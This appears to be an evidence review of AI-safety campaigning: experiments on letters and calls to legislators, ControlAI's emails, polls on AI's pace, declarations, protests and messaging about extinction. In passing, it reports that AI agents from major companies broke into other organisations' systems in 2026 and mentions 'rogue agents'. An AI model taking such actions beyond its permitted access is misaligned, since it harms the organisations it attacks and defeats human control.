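Offices also treat some constituents better than others. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Porter Magee, 2020) describes how Daniel Butler and David Broockman sent 4,859 emails to state legislators asking for help with registering to vote. They signed some "Jake Mueller" and others "DeShawn Jackson", names that Americans tend to associate with white and Black people respectively. Legislators answered 60.5% of the Mueller emails and 55.3% of the Jackson emails. But reply rates are a poor measure of influence, because a legislator can answer every letter and still vote as before.

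### Votes on smoking and bullying

The first experiment on votes took place in New Hampshire, where a coalition was campaigning for smoke-free workplaces. Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, randomly divided 120 of the state's legislators into two groups. The coalition's software directed supporters' emails to legislators in only one group. Because the assignment was random, the emails probably caused any large difference in how the groups voted.

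*Writing Your Representatives*, an Effective Altruism Forum review of the evidence, reports that the emails increased support for the bill by 20 percentage points in two pivotal votes, on whether to shelve it and whether to pass it. Legislators received only about three emails each, but a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three is less trivial than it sounds.

The true effect could be much smaller or larger than 20 points, because 120 legislators is a small sample. If the two groups were equal in size and the votes were close, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 38 points.

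Bergan and a colleague, Richard Cole, ran the second experiment in Michigan in 2011 (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). An alliance of health groups wanted a law requiring every public school to have a policy against bullying. The researchers randomly assigned each of the state's 148 legislators to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm telephoned the legislators' constituents, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm immediately connected anyone who agreed to the legislator's office, and spread the calls over two weeks.

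Legislators whom the researchers assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. If 60 out of 100 legislators would have supported a bill without calls, an effect of this size would raise the number to 71 or 72.

The number of calls made no detectable difference. Bergan suggests that state legislators rarely hear from constituents about most bills, so a handful of calls is enough to get their attention. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from extra calls, but the effect was, if anything, slightly weaker for legislators with a target of 65 calls than for the others. A campaign with 650 willing callers would probably do better to spread them across 30 undecided legislators than to direct them all at ten.

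Bergan and Cole also tested whether the effect of contact varied with a legislator's party, gender or how close their last election had been, and found no differences they could confidently distinguish from chance. But a sample of 148 legislators is too small to detect anything except a large difference, so this doesn't show that all legislators are equally easy to persuade.

### Telling legislators what voters think

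One explanation for these results is that legislators want to follow opinion in their districts but don't know what it is. Their staff often don't know either. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked senior congressional staff in August 2016 what their constituents thought about gun control, carbon pollution, repealing Obama's health care law, infrastructure spending and the minimum wage. They compared the answers with polling data and found that staff misjudged their constituents on all five issues, often thinking them more conservative than they were.

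Only 9.6% of the staff approached took part, giving a sample of 101 people from 91 offices, and Democratic offices were over-represented. 80% of respondents said constituents' opinions were very or extremely important to the advice they gave, so the errors did not come from people who openly disregarded the public.

Congressional staff who had more contact with businesses and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership groups tended to be less accurate in judging constituents' opinions. In an experiment by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, staff were also more likely to treat a letter as representative of the district if it came from a business rather than an ordinary constituent. AI companies also write to Congress, so a constituent's letter may be competing with theirs.

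Telling legislators what their constituents think can change how they vote. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals before a special session of the legislature in 2008. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

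This effect is not directly comparable with the 12 and 20 points from Michigan and New Hampshire, because it measures legislators' agreement with their districts rather than their support for a bill. Some legislators learned that their constituents disliked the proposals, so accurate information could reduce support for a bill. A campaign for a popular measure could still benefit from sending each legislator a local poll, if it was willing to publish unfavourable results too.

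There is too little evidence to conclude that legislators in the New Mexico study were influenced by information sent to their colleagues. A later reanalysis by Alexander Coppock suggested that they were, which would have meant campaigners could inform a few members and rely on them to tell the rest. But Coppock found a coding error in the reanalysis and withdrew the conclusion in *Information Spillovers* (2016).

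Legislators may also ignore information about public opinion. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 legislators to look up their constituents' views on an online dashboard. Despite repeated reminders and other outreach, only 11% opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who opened it were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought.

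The two results are compatible. In New Mexico, the researchers sent legislators a few figures about proposals they were about to vote on, whereas busy offices had to look up the dashboard themselves. Kalla and Porter also measured legislators' beliefs, not their votes. Still, their result suggests that publishing polls and waiting for politicians to find them may not be enough.

### Lobbyists with facts

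Professional campaigners often bring legislators expert information instead of local opinion. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether this works in four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators facts about pending legislation, and the researchers checked which legislators publicly supported it.

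| Lobbyist | Legislators | Information | Measure of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen advocate for veterans, himself a disabled veteran | 81 | Face-to-face briefings on veterans' bills | Cosponsoring a bill |
| In-house lobbyist for a private college | 210 | Emailed research on two education programmes | Tweeting in support |
| The same lobbyist, a year later | 206 | The same kind of research, by email and post | Tweeting in support |
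| President of a colleges' trade association | 196 | Emailed forecasts of the benefits of student aid | Tweeting in support |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. In the first three experiments, support was one to three percentage points lower when the lobbyist had provided information, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the fourth, no legislator in either group tweeted.

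The first experiment also included a member of the legislature's own staff, who gave the same information to other legislators. These legislators were over 10 percentage points more likely to cosponsor a bill, an increase of more than 60% over the usual rate. But the staff member had happened to get more of the popular bills, which inflated both figures. After the researchers allowed for this, the effect was about 4 percentage points, which is the more reliable estimate.

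These results are more relevant to ControlAI's advisers than to constituents, because they concern facts that a lobbyist supplies. They do not show that all lobbying fails. Camp and colleagues note that their lobbyists arrived after legislators had largely finished drafting the bills, and that lobbyists may have more influence earlier. Asking a legislator for a tweet is also unusual.

Other experiments that Camp and colleagues cite suggest that the effect of lobbying depends on who does it and where. Telephone calls from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In another experiment, lobbying a legislator's aide worked over dinner but not in the capitol building.

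### Form messages and personal ones

Congressional staff say they prefer messages that constituents have written themselves. The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, has asked senior staff how much different kinds of contact would influence an undecided member. In 2010, 97% said that a visit from a constituent would have at least some influence. According to the summary of the foundation's findings in *Writing Your Representatives*, staff rated personal messages above visits from lobbyists, and those visits above form messages, though most said that form messages had some influence. It mattered little whether a message came by post, email or telephone.

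In another survey, about 70% of offices said that if the member was undecided, fewer than 50 personalised messages would be enough to make them consider taking the requested action. This is encouraging for a small campaign, although an office that considers an action may still not take it.

Surveys like these are weaker evidence than votes. Aides have a reason to say that constituents' letters make a difference, even in a confidential survey, because saying otherwise would mean admitting that their office does its job badly. They may also be wrong about what changed their boss's mind. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that lobbyists said the opposite, that politicians pay more attention to lobbyists than to constituents, but lobbyists have their own reasons for saying so. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used a method that let staff answer anonymously, and estimated that about 45% had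 changed their opinion of a bill after an interest group gave money to their member.

Neither voting experiment compared personal messages with form messages, so they do not show whether personal messages work better. The New Hampshire emails were probably mostly form messages, and they seem to have worked. The Michigan callers spoke in their own voices, but a consultant had told them about the bill a minute earlier and suggested what to say. So messages that took little effort could change votes in offices that received few messages.

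Congressional staff, by contrast, tend to discount or ignore mass campaigns that advocacy groups organise online, and up to 90% of the messages their offices receive may be templates. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* offers an explanation. Legislators used to be able to treat a large pile of letters as a sign that people cared, because each letter took time and money to send. A group can now produce 10,000 emails for about the same cost as 100, so the number of messages is a much weaker sign of how many voters feel strongly.

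*Writing Your Representatives* estimates that a personal letter takes about ten times as long as a form letter. It is worth writing, then, only if it has ten times the effect, or if the office has already received so many form letters that one more would add nothing. Offices in Congress probably reach that point quite often on well-known issues. Someone with two minutes to spare can still send a form letter, since even sceptical offices may add it to the count.

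### Letters written by AI

Language models make it easy to produce thousands of letters that all look personal. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would notice. They sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, generated the rest. Legislators answered the human-written emails more often, but by less than two percentage points.

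The experiment measured replies, so it cannot show whether either kind of letter changed a vote. It suggests that offices could not reliably tell the two kinds apart, even with a model far weaker than today's. Staff now know that such models exist, so they may trust all unfamiliar letters a little less.

Language models weaken the standard advice to write a personal message. Staff value personal letters partly because they take effort to write, but a letter that a model wrote in three seconds can look the same as one that took a person an hour. A constituent can still include something the office can check, such as a street address or the name of a local employer. Meetings and live telephone calls should become more valuable by comparison, because they still take a constituent's time.

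AI-safety campaigners have an extra reason not to use a model to invent constituents' personal reasons for writing. If an office discovered that a campaign against uncontrolled AI had done this, it would have a good excuse to disregard the genuine reasons too. Using a model to correct the grammar of a sincere letter is not comparable, but an aide may not be able to tell the difference.

### What ControlAI's emails achieved

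The only available estimate for an AI campaign covers ControlAI's work in Britain. lgonza and a co-author estimate that the 10,000 or more emails from its British subscribers had by themselves persuaded about 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign the campaign statement. That is at least 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signatory. At one to three minutes per email, each signature took supporters about 17 to 100 hours.

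The tool writes to the user's own MP, so the extra signatories were presumably MPs. Only about 46 of the 125 signatories were MPs, so the emails may account for between a tenth and a fifth of ControlAI's support in the Commons. That is a useful contribution from a service that relies largely on volunteers' spare time.

Five to ten extra signatories among 650 MPs is an effect of roughly one percentage point, much less than the American experiments would predict. Divided equally, 10,000 emails come to about 15 per MP, not far below the 22 calls that were enough to have an effect in Michigan. An effect of 12 percentage points would have produced 78 extra signatories.

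Several things could explain the gap. Supporters are spread unevenly across constituencies, so some MPs will have received dozens of emails and others none. Most of the emails were probably form messages. The Michigan legislators also had to vote on the bill or visibly avoid doing so, whereas an MP could ignore a request to sign a statement without anyone noticing.

The estimate is also rough. lgonza and the co-author, whose group works with ControlAI, do not explain how they arrived at 5 to 10, and they had no comparison group of MPs who received no emails. An MP might have signed after receiving an email, talking to a colleague and reading a news story about deepfakes, and nobody can say which was decisive. People who work on a campaign may also honestly overestimate the effect of its emails.

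The estimate may also give the emails too little credit, because it covers only their direct effects. An MP who has received twenty letters about superintelligence has a reason to accept a meeting with ControlAI. About half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after meeting its staff. If emails had led to ten extra meetings with such politicians, they would have produced about five more signatures, which ControlAI would have credited to its advisers.

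Experiments on access make this plausible. Porter Magee describes an experiment in which Michelle Chin and colleagues gave 69 congressional schedulers and senior staff a set of meeting requests and asked them to fill in a mock diary. Constituents' requests had a significant advantage, while a link to a political action committee, which raises money for candidates, made no significant difference.

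Money may matter more to real offices than to staff taking part in an exercise. In a field experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and described the attendees as either local constituents or local campaign donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often for the donors. Constituents' emails may help a campaign get a meeting, but they do not give every campaign equal access.

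ControlAI could get a much better estimate cheaply. It could choose half of the MPs who had not signed, ask supporters in those constituencies to write first, and compare the two halves on signatures and accepted meetings a few months later. It could then send its usual request to supporters in the other constituencies, so few would lose the chance to take part. Bergan's experiments ran within real campaigns in much the same way.

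### From state bills to a ban on superintelligence

Bergan warns that constituents' calls would presumably have less effect on more publicised and polarising issues. The Michigan bullying bill got little press coverage, and the parties had no settled positions on it. It met some opposition, including from a conservative Christian group, but most legislators could support it with little political risk.

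A member of Congress is also harder to reach. Congressional offices typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, and probably receive more now. To match the New Hampshire rate of three emails per 3,000 residents, a campaign would have to send about 760 emails to each member of the House of Representatives. To match, per resident, the 22 calls to a member of Michigan's lower house, it would need roughly 185 calls. Campaigns can reach those numbers in a few districts, but doing so in all 435 would be much harder.

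*Writing Your Representatives* includes a model meant to allow for this. It starts with an effect somewhat smaller than the experiments found and uses past congressional votes to estimate how often a small shift would have changed the result. It then scales up for population and doubles the number of messages needed, because Congress gets more attention than a state legislature. The median estimate is 17,000 messages to change one result in a legislature like Michigan's and 2.2 million in Congress, with a range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million.

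By the same model, 19,000 messages would give a campaign about a 1% chance of changing a vote in Congress. ControlAI's users have sent more than 195,000 messages, but not all went to Congress about the same bill, and many asked for a general position on superintelligence rather than a vote. If all of them had gone to Congress about one bill, the chance would be about 10%.

The model also assumes that each message adds a little to the chance of success, although the number of calls made no detectable difference in Michigan. If the first few messages have most of the effect, campaigns should spread their supporters more widely than the model implies. The model is best used for rough comparisons. For example, it suggests that a message about a state AI bill is worth far more than one about a federal bill, unless the federal bill matters more than a hundred times as much.

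Mass pressure on Congress seemed to work in one older case. In 1984 the House voted 323 to 53 for a $10 billion programme to clean up hazardous waste, but the Senate did not act on it. The following year the House replaced a similar bill with a much weaker one. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, then mobilised its members in more than 200 districts for five months, and the House passed a stronger version by 391 to 33. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many representatives would have supported the stronger version anyway. Most of the House had supported the idea a year earlier, so the Sierra Club was asking many representatives to return to a position they had already taken.

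A ban on superintelligence is a much bigger request. No legislature has passed one, large companies would lose from it, and many legislators would worry about what other countries might do. In Britain, by lgonza's count, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 documented meetings about AI with ministers between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. An MP who hears from 15 constituents has to weigh their views against the government's, which has already refused to support the ban. Even MPs who are convinced by the letters may never get to vote on it.

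Like the bullying bill, AI regulation still has support across parties, and many legislators have not yet taken a firm position on it. Asking a legislator to cosponsor a modest measure, such as a bill requiring companies to report serious incidents, is closer to what the experiments tested than asking for a ban. The evidence is therefore strongest for messages to state legislators about a particular bill that will soon come to a vote. Such messages are a small part of what ControlAI and PauseAI ask their supporters to send.

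## How do campaigns try to move public opinion?

Campaigns try to move public opinion with signed declarations, advertisements, protests, 80,000 Hours' videos and films such as *The AI Doc*. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, but few act on that opinion, and legislators who never hear about AI from voters have little reason to act. Campaigners therefore need to make existing concern stronger and more visible at least as much as they need to create new concern.

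### What Americans already think

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Across the polls, between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Question, shortened | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% |
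| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 55% stop or slow down | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | Should companies stop or slow down until their systems' safety can be evaluated, keep going or move faster? | 77% stop or slow down | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
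| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% |

The lowest and highest figures come from CBS and Quinnipiac polls about a week apart, both of which asked what AI companies should do. The results differ by 22 percentage points, far more than the margins of error of 2.5 and 3.5 points can explain. Much of the gap is probably due to the wording. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and offered a stop or slowdown "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives respondents a reason to wait and suggests that the wait will end, while the CBS question did neither. In the CBS poll, 12% said companies should stop, compared with 30% in the Quinnipiac poll.

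The other three pollsters asked about the pace of AI, not about what companies should do. Someone might think AI is moving too fast and still want American companies to keep going so that Chinese ones don't overtake them. None of the five questions mentioned China or any other drawback of slowing down, and support would probably be lower if they had. None was about a ban on superintelligence either, so campaigners cannot cite these polls as evidence of support for one.

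Campaigns also run their own polls. For the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements about AI. The Institute reported that more than eight in ten rejected "fast-and-loose development", a phrase that few people would defend. The most popular principle, with 83% support, was that humanity must remain in control of AI. A legislator learns little from that result about which law voters want, because people who disagree about every AI bill in Congress could all support the principle.

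Concern is also different from priority. All five questions in the table are about AI alone, so respondents never had to weigh it against prices, health care or immigration. Pollsters measure priority in other ways, such as by asking people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. Someone can sincerely tell AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast and still vote on the cost of groceries. A legislator can more safely ignore a large majority who are concerned about AI but vote on other issues than a small minority who would change their vote over it.

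Republicans and Democrats are both concerned about the pace of AI, but not equally. In three of the four polls that reported results by party, most Republicans said AI was moving too fast. The gap between the parties was 10 points in Fox's January poll and between 22 and 27 points in the autumn polls. In September President Trump had rejected calls to slow down, and Democrats had begun attacking the administration's resistance to regulation. Because the polls used different questions, it is impossible to say how much the gap grew, but a widening gap would hurt campaigns that need votes from both parties.

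### Signed declarations

The Future of Life Institute has organised three of the best-known declarations on AI. The pause letter of March 2023 made the most specific request, a six-month halt, and its signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No major company paused and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, one of the most famous signatories, started an AI company, xAI, that year.

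The letter attracted a great deal of press coverage and showed that people who understood the technology were worried about it. That may have changed opinions, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were in the news at the same time, and either could have worried people on its own.

The Institute sought signatories from well outside the technology world for its October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The first to sign included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the businessman Richard Branson, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry. A voter who has never heard of Hinton may still trust Beck. The Institute announced a poll with the statement so that it could present famous people and the public as wanting the same thing.

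The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 took more organising, because its supporters helped write it. They drafted it over several in-person workshops, then met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. A press report excerpted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes a gathering of about 90 people at a Marriott hotel there in early January. The guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, people who had tried to recruit Bernie Sanders to run for president, and Trump supporters from the media.

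The secrecy presumably helped, because a conservative broadcaster who had seen the guest list in advance might have stayed away, or faced complaints from listeners before there was any text to defend.

Each group could find its own concern in the declaration. The unions that signed include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members fear that AI will take their work. The Institute for Family Studies and several Christian leaders worry about children forming attachments to chatbots. Progressive groups such as Public Citizen have long opposed the concentration of power in large companies. For the AI-risk groups, the declaration included a theme called "Keeping Humans in Charge".

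The fear of being replaced ties these concerns together. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and helped coordinate the project, told Dawn that AI could help humanity flourish but that the world was on a path he called a "race to replace". To an actor, this can mean being replaced at work; to a parent, a chatbot replacing a child's friends; and to an AI-risk campaigner, machines replacing people as decision-makers.

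Nobody has shown that any of the three declarations changed public opinion. They are more clearly useful with politicians, because a Republican who is nervous about regulating business can point to Beck's signature, and a Democrat can point to the teachers' union.

### "Protect What's Human"

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute started advertising directly to voters through a campaign called Protect What's Human. Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that it could spend up to $8 million. The campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with an initial investment of six to seven figures in each state.

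The Institute said that several of these states were considering new AI laws and that ordinary people's views were missing from the 2026 election. All five states were also due to elect a US senator that November, so the advertisements would reach voters whose opinions candidates especially wanted to know.

The advertisements are about work and family. They praise the hands that built America and argue that no machine can be proud of its work or bring up a child to be good. Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her son's death, says in the announcement that families, teachers and doctors should care for children. The announcement, including the script it quotes, doesn't mention extinction or a ban on superintelligence, although a ban is the Institute's main demand. Viewers persuaded by the advertisements might support a law on chatbots for children without ever thinking about superintelligence.

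If the Institute spent the whole $8 million in the first five states, it would have about 26 cents for each of their roughly 30 million residents. That can pay for a noticeable campaign, but people also see many other political advertisements in an election year.

The announcement includes no target for changing opinion and no plan to measure any change. According to it, large majorities in all five states already strongly supported regulating AI. If so, the Institute could not learn much by asking people afterwards whether they supported regulation. It would need to ask whether AI had become more important to their vote, and compare people who had seen the advertisements with similar people who had not. The most reliable way to make that comparison would be to choose at random which towns saw the advertisements first.

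Experiments on election advertising give campaigns reason to expect only small effects from advertisements. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on about 34,000 people. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020) reports that an advertisement changed voting intentions by less than one percentage point on average. Advertisements about AI could be more effective, because people have heard less about AI than about presidential candidates and may hold weaker opinions. They could also be less effective, because a viewer who agrees with them has no obvious next step, such as voting for a named candidate.

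### Marches and rallies

PauseAI UK held its first protest in 2023, outside Google DeepMind's London office. Two people came, including Joseph Miller, who is now the group's director. The table shows reported attendance at later protests.

| Date | Event | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI protest, London | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | March past AI companies' offices, London | About 300 |
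| 13 April 2026 | PauseAI US rally at the Capitol, Washington | Close to 100 |
| 17 September 2026 | "Stop the AI Race" rally, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 20 October 2026 | National walkout, outside OpenAI's San Francisco office | About two dozen |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI march to Downing Street, London | Hundreds, or around 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds |

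Estimates of a march's size can differ widely. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* put the February march at 300 people at its peak. Pull the Plug, which organised it with PauseAI, counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly afterwards. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". The lowest figure is the most believable, because PauseAI (2026) claimed only "more than 300" in its press release, and organisers rarely underestimate their crowds.

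The February marchers came for many different reasons. PauseAI wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind already had in principle. Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies with legal force. Many marchers talked to Transformer's reporter about data centres and water. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came because AI companies had used work like theirs without permission, and one had sewn a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". Most of the people the reporter asked had not followed that week's big AI story, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so the organisers had reached well beyond people who follow AI closely.

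A march that combines groups with different demands is bigger, but a politician watching it may not know what the marchers want. PauseAI could not honestly tell an MP that 300 people had marched for an international treaty when some of them had marched over copyright.

In April, PauseAI US held a rally at the Capitol alongside PauseCon, where volunteers lobbied Congress for a treaty. At the rally, De Simone asked the crowd to imagine NASA launching astronauts on rockets it could not steer, with a 20% chance of an explosion, and said that AI companies were doing the same with the whole planet.

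The American protests that reporters counted in the autumn were small. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people outside a large technology conference. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) gives the same number for the San Francisco part of a national walkout on 20 October, and reports rallies in 50 cities and college campuses. Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had launched in August, organised the walkout. If the San Francisco turnout was typical of the 50 locations, about 1,200 people took part across the country.

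Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists mostly progressive partners, including the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and National Nurses United. These groups can bring members and experience that the AI-risk groups lack, but their involvement may lead Republicans to see opposition to AI as a left-wing cause. The Pro-Human AI Declaration's organisers worked hard to avoid that.

London's crowds grew faster. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reported hundreds of people at PauseAI's November march from the BBC to Downing Street. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put attendance at around 1,000, and PauseAI called it its largest rally so far. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led a march along a similar route behind giant heads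 of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills and Murden (2026), the latter in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, each counted hundreds.

*One year of PauseAI UK* describes an imagined future in which the group's protests double in size every seven months until a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister agrees to negotiate a pause. If 1,000 people came in November, PauseAI is ahead of that schedule, which would have taken it from 300 people to about 700. But reaching a million from 1,000 takes ten more doublings, or almost six years. One reader made a similar calculation and doubted that the marches would grow quickly enough to matter before AI became extremely capable. Few protest movements keep doubling for that long, because they run out of people who are easy to recruit.

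A march can still reach people who do not attend. The February march led to stories in the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Independent* and *MIT Technology Review*, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Press coverage is much cheaper than advertising, which helps a group with little money, but journalists choose what to report and may lose interest in a march of 300 people once they have covered one.

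### Organising before the 2028 election

Humans in Control is trying to build a volunteer organisation that lasts longer than a march. Its paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams. In August 2026 Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over from Vael Gates as its director. The group is building chapters in the states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, and runs an online programme for volunteers elsewhere.

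The plan relies on how primaries work. Early in a campaign, candidates are still deciding what they think about new issues, and they spend months meeting voters in person in small states that vote early. A few dozen volunteers who keep coming to events and asking what the candidate would do about AI can therefore get more attention there than they could in a large state just before the general election. Humans in Control hopes that whoever wins will take executive action on AI in early 2029 and eventually negotiate an international agreement against building AI that people cannot control.

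Volunteers were due to give presentations on AI risk in towns across the country on 14 November 2026. Humans in Control admits it is too early to know whether its volunteers will stay and lead teams without close help from staff. Its organisers also worry that chapters may grow too slowly for 2028, and that people who join because of scams or child safety may not want to campaign about loss of control. Even if everything goes well, the first results would come in 2029, which is late for anyone who expects superintelligence before then.

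### Obstruction and radical groups

The London marches were lawful or close to it. Transformer reported that the February march briefly stopped traffic on a main road, as large marches often do. At the December march, the police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* describes the group as non-violent, but non-violent protest can still break the law. For example, the police can arrest people who sit down in a road and refuse to move.

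Some activists deliberately obstruct AI companies. Members of Stop AI, an American group separate from PauseAI, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office, and the police have arrested several of them. Extinction Rebellion, which helped organise the December march, became famous in 2019 for blocking roads and bridges in London.

Campaigners disagree about whether such tactics help, but researchers have studied the question in other movements. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) had people read about or watch protests for several causes. Extreme actions, such as blocking a highway or damaging property, made people less supportive of the movement than moderate protests did. Extreme actions also get publicity, so activists may have to choose between attention and sympathy.

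A radical group might help a moderate one by making it look reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, using two online experiments, on animal rights and climate change, with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, but not when it had radical aims and used ordinary tactics.

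This matters for AI campaigns because their most radical groups mostly pursue radical aims with ordinary tactics. ControlAI, for example, wants to ban superintelligence but sends advisers to meet MPs. Campaigners sometimes hope that calls for a ban will make a transparency law seem moderate, but these experiments don't support that hope, at least for the general public. Legislators may react differently because they have to choose between actual bills.

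Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the motorway around London for a week. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024) reports surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else could have caused the change.

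British people already knew Friends of the Earth and were unlikely to confuse it with Just Stop Oil. AI groups are newer and have similar names. A newspaper reader who sees that Stop AI has blocked a doorway may confuse it with PauseAI or Stop the AI Race, which are separate groups. PauseAI could then lose sympathy because of something it did not do.

### Have the campaigns changed public opinion?

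The five polls cannot show whether concern rose in 2026. Only Fox's poll came before the summer, when AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. The Economist's 71% in October is higher than Fox's 59% in January, but CBS's 55% in September is lower. To measure a change, a pollster has to ask the same question in the same way before and after the break-ins.

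Even if such a poll showed a rise, the campaigns could not take credit for it. The break-ins received wide coverage, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of development. Both gave people good reason to become more worried, even if they had never seen an advertisement or a march.

PauseAI UK's growth suggests that events matter a lot. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people had signed up within days in September, after stories about rogue agents and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Miller, who had been campaigning for three years, said that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". PauseAI's own activities had changed little that month.

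The years of campaigning may still have mattered. PauseAI's leaders argue that a movement has to exist before a crisis to make use of it, and in September frightened people had a group to join and Miller was available to talk to reporters. But signing up takes only a minute, and few of the new supporters went on to march. Even if only 20,000 people joined in September and everyone at the November march was one of them, at most about one in twenty of the new supporters marched.

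## Should campaigns stress extinction or present harms?

Campaigns that want the public's attention should probably start with harms people already recognise, such as lost jobs and chatbots that endanger children. In message tests from 2025 and 2026, people responded better to these than to warnings of extinction alone. But the tests measured what people found persuasive, not whether they went on to contact a legislator. A campaign that never mentions extinction may win laws that do nothing to prevent it.

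### Three ways to describe the danger

ControlAI and PauseAI tell everyone plainly that AI could cause human extinction. Their best argument for doing so is that legislators will not ban something unless they know why it is dangerous. García Martínez also warns campaigners against arguments that others can't repeat. An MP who backs ControlAI because of deepfakes will struggle to explain to a colleague why superintelligence should be illegal.

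The difficulty with stressing extinction is that voters can believe the warning without making AI a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

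A few people may react too strongly to warnings of extinction. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. One attack is too little evidence that such warnings cause violence. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a lawful outlet.

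In its guide for legislators, the Center for Humane Technology starts with children, jobs and liability, and mentions catastrophe only briefly. Voters can picture the victims of present harms, and legislators already know how to write laws about such harms. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that worrying about everyday problems doesn't stop people believing in Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. McCoy attributes both dangers to giving unaccountable companies too much power.

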